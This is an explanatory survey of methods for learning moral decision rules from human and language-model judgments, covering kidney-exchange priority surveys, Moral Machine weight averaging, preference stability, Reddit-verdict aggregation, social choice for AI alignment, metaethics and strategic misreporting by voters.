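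This doesn't mean that individual participants added up points, because a pooled score can fit a weighted sum even if nobody weighs the features against each other. Suppose that four ninths of the participants had looked only at age, three ninths only at drinking and two ninths only at cancer, and had tossed a coin whenever the two patients were alike in that respect. The ranking would have been the same, although the percentages would have been closer together.

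Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between sets of transplants of the maximum size. They simulated five years of a kidney exchange 20 times with and without these tie-breaks. Both versions matched about 62% of patients overall. Without the tie-breaks, every type of patient had about the same chance of a match, but with them, the top-ranked type was nearly twice as likely to get one as the bottom-ranked type. Almost all of the effect was on "underdemanded" pairs, in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. These pairs are the hardest to match and compete for scarce transplants, while the exchange matches most other pairs whatever their priority.

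The sizes of the scores hardly mattered. When Freedman and colleagues replaced them with equally spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, the simulated exchange matched each type of patient about as often as before. This largely answers the criticism that a Bradley–Terry score measures how likely people are to choose a patient, not how much good the transplant does. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but this doesn't show that people consider saving the young patient nine times as valuable.

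### Averaging the weights of 1.3 million people

That criticism comes from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They built a model of each voter, using 18 million answers from 1.3 million users of the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars. They described each possible outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and how many of them are children, doctors or dogs. Each voter has a weight for every feature. The voter's utility for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features plus some random noise, and the voter picks the outcome with the higher utility. If β is the list of weights, the probability of choosing x over z is

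Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For each voter, the learner finds the weights that make the voter's answers most probable. It then averages the weights over all voters, and in a new dilemma the car chooses the outcome with the highest average utility.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the learner has averaged the weights, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The option with the highest average utility is among the winners under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The Borda count and many other common rules meet these conditions.

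The averaging step therefore determines the result, which can differ from that of a majority vote on each weight. Suppose two voters give a feature a weight of 1 and a third gives it −3. Most of the weights are positive, but their average is −1/3. A large weight in this model means that the feature reliably sways the voter's answers, so one consistent voter can outweigh two less consistent ones.

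The voters gave only about 14 answers each, too few to learn 23 weights. If the 14 comparisons are linearly independent, any possible pattern of answers can be fitted perfectly by some set of weights, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the voter uses weights. The likelihood also keeps rising as those weights grow, so the software has to limit them. In simulations with 20 artificial voters, ten features and five options, the learned weights gave the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may not be enough for accurate models, but expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average.

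The test on the real data covered only the averaging. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same outcome as a Borda count among the learned voter models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for a vote among the models. But the agreement would be just as high if the models misrepresented every voter, because the test compares the models only with their own average.

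### Asking the same question again

Both systems relied on surveys that each person took once, so their data could not be used to distinguish settled opinions from passing ones. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions and repeated the same six pairs of patients, with the patients and their features in a different order. They analysed only the people who had given at least 300 answers, 19 in a first study and 52 in a second.

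They defined stability as the share of repeats on which a person gave their more frequent answer. In the second study, stability was above 99% on the three pairs designed to be easy and between 86% and 88% on the three designed to be controversial. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. On the controversial pairs, individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

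A stability of 86% means that a person's answers to the same question on two occasions differ about one time in five. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the reason. On one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. The best predictor of instability was a small difference between the two patients' weighted totals, which Boerstler and colleagues calculated from their estimates of how much weight each person gave each feature. The rank correlation was 0.54 on the controversial pairs.

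Real errors therefore fit neither standard model well. The same person answers differently on different days, so the errors don't come purely from a distorted rule, and they cluster on the hard cases, so they aren't random flips at a uniform rate. Repeating the question helps with such lapses. If a person departs from their usual answer 14% of the time at random, the majority of three answers matches the usual one about 95% of the time. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the close calls are also the most informative about where a person draws the line, so a learner most needs reliable answers on the cases where people's answers are least stable.

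Unstable answers can also reverse a majority. Suppose 55% of judges lean towards patient A but choose A only 70% of the time, while the other 45% always choose B. If a survey asks each judge once, A gets about 38.5% of the votes. If everyone were equally unstable, the margin would shrink but the same side would win. On one of the controversial pairs in the study, 52.9% of the answers favoured one patient. With 52 people, the sampling error is about five percentage points, so this pair has no clear majority even before accounting for instability.

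Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared their predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people did so for 73.4%. The researchers find it surprising that people agree with themselves so little more than with each other. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because each model of a different person used all of that person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so had far less data. A better benchmark is an artificial judge who follows a fixed list of priorities without error, starting with time on the waiting list. Models trained on single sessions from that judge made the same prediction for 88.6% of pairs, so roughly half of the disagreement between a person's session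 models would occur even if the person were perfectly consistent.

The participants were online volunteers in the United States with nothing at stake, and only about a third of those recruited for the second study finished all ten sessions. Doctors' or patients' judgments might be more stable, or unstable in different ways.

### Whether simple rules fit individuals

A conjunction can't describe most of these judges because a rule such as "x1 and x3" selects neither patient when one is younger and the other is healthier. In comparisons between patients, only conjunctions with a single condition avoid this problem. The weighted rules in Zhang and Conitzer's model are much closer to what people do, although people's weights differ in size as well as direction.

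*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) compares models fitted to individual people in two kidney datasets. A Bradley–Terry model based on weighted features predicted 90% of answers in the first dataset and 78% in the second. Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted 83% and 79%. A drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold, reached 88% in the second dataset, so people's inconsistency does not explain all of the other models' errors there.

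Predictive accuracy is weak evidence of the form of a person's rule. For one participant, a two-stage model designed to follow human reasoning more closely was right 78% of the time and a simple weighted classifier 76%, a smaller difference than the reported variation in either figure. Yet the weighted classifier missed part of how the participant decided. The two models are therefore interchangeable for a learner that only has to predict verdicts, but not for one that has to recover the rule.

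In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public and asked them to explain their choices between kidney patients. Ten applied thresholds or otherwise changed a feature before using it. Some, for example, cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Several had learned from the interviewer that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and counted waiting time only once it reached that range.

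Yes-or-no features of the kind Zhang and Conitzer use can represent thresholds, such as "has at least one dependent." But people set their thresholds in different places, so the rule class needs a feature for each threshold, and the learner needs more verdicts.

A habit that several participants shared is harder to accommodate. They ignored small differences in a feature, even one they considered relevant. Suppose a judge gives priority to the patient who will gain more years of life, unless the difference is five years or less, in which case the longer wait decides:

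| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 15 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 5 |

This judge prefers B to A and C to B because those differences are small and the preferred patient has waited longer. But the judge prefers A to C because ten years is a large difference. No scores for the three patients can reproduce these choices, so neither the Bradley–Terry model nor any weighted sum fits this judge exactly, even though the judge makes no errors.

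The interviews also reveal two problems with part-by-part voting. Eight participants used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. If a survey lists both features, judges with the same concern may split their votes between them, as in the earlier example of stairs, walking and shopping. People can also support the same condition for different reasons. Some counted past drinking because it might predict how well the patient would look after the new kidney, and others because it made the patient responsible for the illness. The two groups would agree about a patient who still drinks heavily but could disagree about one who stopped years ago, and a vote on "drank less" doesn't show which reason a judge had.

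Some changes of answer reflect further thought rather than noise. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants changed an opinion as they thought about new cases. Six were unsure of some judgments, and some of these six said that more information about the patients might change their decision. A learner that treats the first answer as a fixed rule, or averages it with the later one, may miss what the participant would say after thinking it through. Because the sample was small and chosen for a range of views, these counts show that such reasoning occurs, but not how common it is.

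### Voting on the reasons in Reddit comments

Most surveys record only verdicts, but on some internet forums people also give their reasons. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, used a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and commenters say whether the fault lies with the poster, the other side, both or neither. They wanted to give well-argued minority views more influence than popularity alone would. They selected 600 posts on which commenters strongly disagreed. If every commenter on a post had blamed either only the poster or only the other side, the post would have qualified only if at least about 32% of them disagreed with the majority.

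GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, read the comments and recorded four yes-or-no answers for each: according to this comment, did the poster cause harm, intend it, show empathy and apologise? It also rated the quality of each comment from 1 to 5 on five scales. These ratings determine the comment's weight:

- on harm and intent, (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias
- on empathy and apology, (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias

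Each weight lies between 2 and 50. Z3, a program that solves systems of logical constraints, then finds the four answers that contradict the smallest total weight of comments. A fixed table turns them into a verdict:

| Harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | the other side |
| yes | yes | either | the poster |
| yes | no | yes | neither |
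| yes | no | no | both |

Munir and colleagues say the solver makes the result logically coherent, but they give it no hard constraints, so it can choose any combination of the four answers. The total penalty is the sum of a separate penalty for each question, so the solver minimises it by choosing the answer with more weight behind it on each one. The method is therefore a weighted vote on four questions followed by a fixed decision table, which is a form of premise-based voting. Apart from ties, a spreadsheet would give the same results. In Munir and colleagues' example, an expert with a weight of 50 outvotes ten trolls with a weight of 5 each, but the trolls' weights also add up to 50, so this would be a tie.

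The method can also produce the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three comments have equal weight. The first says there was both harm and intent, the second says there was harm but no intent, and the third says there was intent but no harm. Only the first implies that the poster is at fault, but harm and intent each have a two-to-one majority, so the poster is at fault according to the table.

The solver's verdict differed from the forum's on 372 of the 600 posts (62%). The forum's verdict is the label of the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes), although Munir and colleagues call it the majority label. The 62% therefore doesn't show how often the solver departs from a majority vote of the commenters.

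Most of the changes moved the blame onto the poster. Munir and colleagues' explanation is that people who write popular comments tend to accept the poster's side of the story and follow early opinion, while people who write better-argued comments notice what the poster left out. This is plausible, but the decision table could have the same effect, because it has no separate question about whether the poster had a good reason. If GPT-5.1 records harm and intent when a comment describes justified retaliation, the table gives a verdict against the poster even if the commenter didn't blame them. Applying the same table with equal weights, or applying the same weights to the commenters' own verdicts, would help separate these explanations.

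Human reviewers agreed with the solver on 43 of 50 sampled posts (86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 93%). Munir and colleagues mention three independent reviewers in their results section but only a single review per post in their limitations section, so the figure may not reflect any agreement among reviewers. The reviewers did not see the forum's label or the solver's answers to the four questions. Munir and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers saw the solver's final verdict, which could have influenced them.

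If the reviewers didn't see it, the result favours the solver over the top comment. Suppose the solver and the forum differed on 62% of the 50 posts too, so that they disagreed on 31 and agreed on 19. The reviewers rejected the solver's verdict on only seven posts, so they can have agreed with the forum on at most 26 (the 19 plus those seven), or 52%. The reviewers may, however, simply share the values built into the table. Munir and colleagues write in their introduction of a "more principled moral ground truth" beneath the noise of the crowd, but they describe the 86% only as a consistency check.

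The method also depends on how well GPT-5.1 reads the comments. In a separate check of 400 comments, reviewers accepted its reading of 81%. In 7% of cases, it wrongly attributed something to the poster. The solver can't correct such mistakes, although a vote among many comments may outweigh them if the mistakes are not all in the same direction.

### Language models as the judges

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judges with language models in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. They had four older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, score 42,501 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum on a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable) under five moral approaches, such as utilitarianism and deontology. They combined the scores using an adapted version of Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates what scores each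 model typically gives to acceptable and to unacceptable conduct, and how much those scores vary. A model has more influence if its scores clearly separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake judge that scored every dilemma 0 or 1 at random. In a simple average of all five judges, the fake one outweighed the four real models combined. The real models averaged about 0.58 for acceptable conduct and 0.37 for unacceptable conduct, a difference that shifted the five-way average by about 0.17, while the fake judge shifted it by 0.2. The weighted method was barely affected because the fake judge's scores were unrelated to the others'.

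Aggregation can protect against random judges, but not against errors that the models share. Yuan and colleagues compared each model with the consensus it had helped form, using the F1 score, which is 100% for perfect agreement. GPT-4o mini scored between 78% and 89% on the five approaches, while Llama 2 scored only 38% on deontology. The low score could mean that Llama 2 applies deontology incorrectly, or that the other models make similar errors in applying it.

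Yuan and colleagues then adjusted Llama 2's internal representation of the word "deontology" to bring its answers closer to the consensus, and its score rose to 59%. They take such an improvement as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. When they instead used the consensus of four Llama models that mostly disagreed with one another, the adjusted model's score fell slightly. The test can therefore detect a consensus too weak to learn from, but not one that is coherent and wrong. Yuan and colleagues say they are looking for coherence rather than correctness.

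## One shared standard or several

The judges discussed so far were all trying to apply the same correct rule, so when two of them disagreed, at least one was mistaken. People may also disagree because they have different moral standards. Suppose 60% of judges hold "x1 and x2", the other 40% hold "x1 and x3", and everyone applies their own rule perfectly. In the kidney example, both groups require the patient on the left to be younger. The larger group also requires that patient to have drunk less, while the smaller group also requires that patient to be in better general health. The features are independent and each is present half the time, so all eight combinations of the three features are equally likely.

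| Rule | Conflicts with the larger group | Conflicts with the smaller group | Conflicts with all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| x1 and x3 | 25% | 0% | 15% |

The groups disagree on (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), a quarter of all cases. The pooled fit is "x1 and x2", which fits the population best but disagrees with the smaller group on both cases. The casewise majority and the part-by-part vote produce the same rule. The rule "x1, x2 and x3" would be a compromise that agrees with each group on one of the two cases, but it always has more conflicts than the larger group's rule. Even with a 51–49 split, the chosen rule would match the larger group on both cases.

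This is the right result if "x1 and x2" is correct and 40% of judges confuse drinking with general health. But the verdicts would be the same if those judges had a different standard, and then the hospital would have ignored their standard wherever they disagreed with the majority.

### Telling errors from different standards

Asking the same judge again can reveal lapses. If every judge accepts (1, 1, 0) with 60% probability, two answers from the same judge will match 52% of the time, but if 60% of judges always accept it and the rest always reject it, the two answers will always match. On controversial pairs of kidney patients, the participants studied by Boerstler and colleagues gave matching answers about four times in five, so they seem to have had real opinions as well as lapses. But a judge who consistently applies a distorted version of the correct rule also gives matching answers.

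Clusters of judges are another sign of different standards. In the example, two judges from the same group never disagree, while two from different groups disagree on a quarter of cases. But a shared mistake would produce the same pattern, for instance if everyone in the smaller group had read a leaflet that wrongly said drinking has no effect on a transplant. Different standards also don't always form clusters, because people may weigh the features in many slightly different ways.

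The reasons people give are probably more informative. A researcher could correct the leaflet and ask again. Judges who then require x2 had made a factual mistake, while those who say that past drinking shouldn't count whatever its effects have a different standard. Even this isn't conclusive, because people may make up reasons after they have decided, and the standard itself could be wrong. Some judges may also have no firm view and answer only because the survey requires it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) suggests that explicit models of people's priorities could show which priorities are fundamentally at odds and where people are broadly indifferent.

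Treating disagreement as noise can change the result. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney survey to score each answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, this method again amounts to a Borda count. Many developers first replace conflicting choices with the majority's choice, which leads instead to the Copeland rule, where answers are ranked by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda count favours B, which people prefer to a random rival 70% of the time, compared with 60% for A. The Copeland rule favours A, which wins both its contests by 60 to 40. Developers who discard the minority's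 choices as noise lose the information that 40% of people rank A last.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, raise a related worry about correcting people's answers to recover their "true" values, which may not exist. They also warn that someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient opinions.

### What the learned rule would mean

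If realists are right, one rule is correct regardless of what anyone thinks, so the two groups can't both be right about (1, 1, 0). The 60–40 split may then be evidence about which group is right. This view fits Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) extends to median judgments on several issues. A realist should still ask where the groups got their rules. If each group learned its rule at a single school, all their verdicts together may provide little more evidence than the verdicts of two independent judges.

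Relativists believe that a moral judgment can be correct only relative to a standard, such as that of a culture. On this view, neither group is mistaken, and "x1 and x2" only summarizes what the larger group thinks. A relativist might therefore prefer to learn two rules. Conitzer and colleagues discuss building separate AI systems for groups that disagree, much as friends who can't agree on a restaurant may split up for dinner. But if both groups depend on the same supply of kidneys, the hospital needs a single policy.

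Constructivists think moral principles are valid if they result from a suitable procedure or standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts Hume, who used an impartial point of view mainly to explain why people's moral judgments agree, with later philosophers who used such viewpoints to justify principles. For a constructivist, the learned rule has authority only if the procedure that produced it is suitable. A vote among patients who know their own age and drinking habits might not be, because each patient could support the rule that favours them.

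A programmer can put off choosing among these views by treating the correct rule as a useful fiction, as Zhang and Conitzer allow. This lets the programmer calculate how many judges a method needs and compare methods. But the model then treats the smaller group's rule as a distorted copy of the correct one, so it gives no moral reason to compromise with that group.

Perhaps both answers are acceptable on the contested cases. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study this possibility for tasks such as proving a theorem, where many proofs are valid. They show that learning can be much harder if the learner sees only one correct answer to each example instead of all of them. With at most two correct answers, the number of examples needed for an error of ε can grow like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For an error of 1%, that is 10,000 instead of 100,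 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They don't discuss moral judgment, but an ordinary survey has the same limitation, because a judge who says yes to a case doesn't reveal whether no would also have been acceptable. A researcher could ask judges whether the other answer is acceptable too.

### The argument from disagreement

Moral disagreement may be evidence that there is no correct rule. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that moral codes differ because they reflect different ways of life. He held, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. Mackie thought this explained the differences better than the hypothesis that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people do so badly. Zhang and Conitzer's model of distorted copies is a version of the hypothesis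 Mackie rejected.

Realists reply that scientists disagree too, and hardly anyone concludes from this that there are no scientific facts. Mackie answered that scientific disagreements come from speculation based on inadequate evidence, which doesn't explain disagreements about monogamy well. Realists also point out that many moral disagreements depend on factual ones, or on different circumstances. Two hospitals that both want to save as many years of life as possible may adopt different rules because their patients differ. Mackie accepted that people might share some very general principles, but thought they often judge particular acts by an immediate response rather than by applying a principle.

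Another reply is that the argument undermines itself. Philosophers have disagreed about it for decades, so if persistent disagreement showed that a question has no correct answer, there would be no correct answer to whether the argument is sound. This works against the claim that disagreement proves there are no moral facts, but Mackie claimed only that the absence of moral facts explains the disagreement better. How much better depends on how much people would still disagree if they knew the same facts and had nothing to gain. Surveys that record only people's first answers can't measure that.

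### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether, at least in some cases, there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he had turned away from the then-influential project of analysing what moral concepts mean and wanted to describe a general method for making moral decisions.

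Rawls starts by choosing competent judges, people who are reasonably intelligent, know ordinary facts about the world, keep an open mind and understand the interests at stake. He doesn't define competence by their verdicts or principles, since that would make the method circular. Only their considered judgments count. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, must have looked into the facts and feel certain, and must not be consciously applying a moral theory. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places tend to decide similar cases the same way. Rawls then looks for principles that would lead anyone who applied them consistently to the same verdicts as these judges.

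If both groups in the example include competent judges, the stability requirement excludes (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Three conjunctions match the verdicts on the other six cases: "x1 and x2", "x1 and x3" and "x1, x2 and x3". For Rawls, a principle gains support if competent judges come to accept it after open discussion, if it resolves cases that had divided them, and if they sometimes give up a judgment that conflicts with it. He doesn't choose among principles by majority or, as the pooled fit does, treat the verdicts as fixed. One group could change its mind under Rawls's method, but the method could also fail, and Rawls acknowledges that nobody can be certain in advance that such principles exist.

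### Whether voting avoids the moral questions

Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use social choice theory when people disagree about how a system should behave. Existing training methods already combine people's opinions, but in a way that is hard to inspect. They expect a deliberate method to be fairer, to give more accurate answers about facts and to win broader support. They also show how much depends on the method, using 23 voters and three options:

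| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In head-to-head contests, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ranked-pairs method discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, and elects B. If judges ranked three moral rules, these methods could likewise each choose a different one.

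Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue against Conitzer and colleagues that social choice still requires deep moral commitments, but moves them into decisions about whose opinions count, how to elicit and measure those opinions, and which procedure to use.

They make a similar point about combining moral considerations, using the example of a moderation system deciding whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it protects children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and public access but raises concerns about dignity. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, only leaving the photograph up is permissible. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

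Baum and Slavkovik disagree with Conitzer and colleagues mainly about whether voting can replace moral argument, and Baum and Slavkovik are right that it can't. They don't reject voting, and Conitzer and colleagues don't present it as morally neutral, since they ask who should give feedback and whether democratic norms such as counting everyone equally should apply at all. In the two-standards example, the pooled fit gives the larger group every contested case, while using the rule of a randomly chosen judge would give the smaller group its way 40% of the time, and nothing in the verdicts shows which method is fairer.

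Baum and Slavkovik also argue that some decisions shouldn't go to a vote. For example, people who object to nudity could have their own phones block such images, whatever other users think.

The share of people who hold a view may not be the right weight for it. In some systems, if half the population is utilitarian, utilitarianism gets a weight of one half. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that the weight should also depend on the situation. For example, a small firefighting robot with little time to predict consequences should rely less on utilitarian calculations. They show that such adjustments can lead a system to reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose utilitarianism scores two actions 10 and 9, and a duty-based theory scores them 2 and 1. With equal weights, the first action wins by 6 to 5. If the first action's consequences are hard to predict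 and utilitarianism's weight falls to 10% for that action alone, the action's score drops to 2.8 and the second action wins.

### Looking for common ground

A learner can also look for agreement without assuming that anyone is right. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) arranges opinions along a line, for example from unrestricted AI development to a permanent ban on advanced systems. Each voter approves of every statement within some interval and disapproves of the rest. The learner receives a random sample of statements with everyone's verdicts, scores each statement by subtracting its disapprovals from its approvals, and finds the interval with the highest total score. Frequently discussed positions have more influence because more statements about them appear in the sample.

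The method is fast, but the theorem's bound on the sample size is very loose. For 100 voters and the tolerances used in the simulations, the bound is more than 100 billion statements, although fewer than 140,000 were usually enough. A learner that chooses its questions by binary search can find the ends of a voter's interval among 100,000 statements with slightly more than 30 questions. The voters were all simulated, and the statements a real person approves of may not form a single unbroken interval.

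As Blair and colleagues note, maximising this score is equivalent to maximising average agreement with the voters' verdicts. Their method is therefore a pooled fit in which the rules are intervals, and it can count a statement as common ground even if 49% of voters reject it. In the two-standards example, the same objective selects "x1 and x2" again. To find cases that both groups accept, the learner would have to give rejections more weight. If each rejection counts more than one and a half times as much as an acceptance, the 40% who reject (1, 1, 0) outweigh the 60% who accept it, and the result becomes "x1, x2 and x3". Giving rejections more weight is reasonable for a list of shared opinions, where leaving out a disputed statement does little harm. It is harder to justify in decisions about kidneys, because a rejection also affects a patient.

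Social media companies have a similar aim when they look for notes to attach to misleading posts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that such methods have succeeded in practice but lack formal guarantees.

### Judges with a reason to misreport

Judges who want to find the same correct rule have little reason to lie about their verdicts, but judges who want different rules may lie to influence the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two honestly give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person reports 3, the average is 5. Reporting 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to what that person wants. The median is 6 with either report.

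Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study averaging voters' weights to decide self-driving car dilemmas. They assume two groups, each with a single list of weights, represented as an arrow of length one. The groups disagree more often as the angle between their arrows grows. Even if everyone reports their weights honestly, the smaller group wins a smaller share of the contested cases than its share of the population. A group with 40% of the population wins 37% of these cases when the arrows are at right angles, about a quarter at 150 degrees and 11% at 170 degrees.

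If the groups report strategically, the smaller group can pull the average towards its own view by exaggerating the difference, but the larger group can always cancel this out by exaggerating the other way. Suppose the smaller group is 40% of the population and reports an arrow at right angles to the larger group's true one. The larger group then reports an arrow turned 42 degrees the other way, and the average points exactly where the larger group wants. As long as their true arrows are less than 138 degrees apart, neither group can do better by changing its report, and the larger group wins every contested case. At larger angles, at least one group always has a reason to change its report. The analysis assumes that people know the group sizes and the direction of the average, which is more than most survey participants know.

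Taking the median of each weight stops individuals from gaining by lying, but groups can still gain by lying together. If the judges form two groups and the members of each agree with each other, the larger group also wins every contested case, even when everyone is honest.

In the two-standards example, the smaller group can't shift the pooled fit in its favour by lying. It would prefer "x1 and x3" or "x1, x2 and x3", but wherever either rule differs from "x1 and x2", the larger group's verdicts favour "x1 and x2". In other situations lying can help. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) describes a committee whose members report how many teaching assistants in their departments support a strike. Suppose there are three departments of 100 assistants each. In economics 60 oppose the strike, and in each of the other two 44 do, so supporters lead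 by 152 to 148. If the economics representative reports that all 100 oppose it, the committee ends the strike, as most economics assistants wanted.

A method is strategyproof if no judge can gain by lying. One such method counts all of a department's members as siding with its majority. But if slightly more than half of the departments narrowly oppose the strike and the rest support it unanimously, this method ends a strike that about three quarters of the assistants support. Ending the strike overrules about three times as many assistants as continuing it would. Meir and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee a factor below three, even with only two possible outcomes. With richer rule classes, the factor can grow in proportion to the number of judges.

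The learner can get a much better guarantee by adopting the rule of one judge chosen at random, when all n judges judge the same cases and each follows a rule in the class. Judges can't gain by lying, because a judge's report matters only if it becomes the rule. The number of cases on which two judges disagree is at most the sum of the numbers on which each disagrees with the best-fitting rule. Averaging over all pairs, including each judge paired with themselves, shows that the expected number of conflicts with the judges' verdicts is at most 2 − 2/n times the number for the best-fitting rule. In the two-standards example, the random judge's rule conflicts with 12% of verdicts on average, compared with 10% for the pooled fit. If the judges' verdicts don't all fit rules in the class, a more careful way of choosing the judge guarantees a factor of 3 − 2/n.

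These guarantees require every judge to care about the same mix of cases. If the learner sees only a random sample of cases, Meir and colleagues consider full strategyproofness virtually impossible. They instead assume, for example, that judges won't lie for a very small gain. The guarantees also cover how well the learned rule agrees with the judges, not whether it is correct. In the earlier example with ten possible conditions, the pooled fit almost always recovers the correct rule from seven judges, but a randomly chosen judge has exactly the right rule only 35% of the time, however many judges there are.
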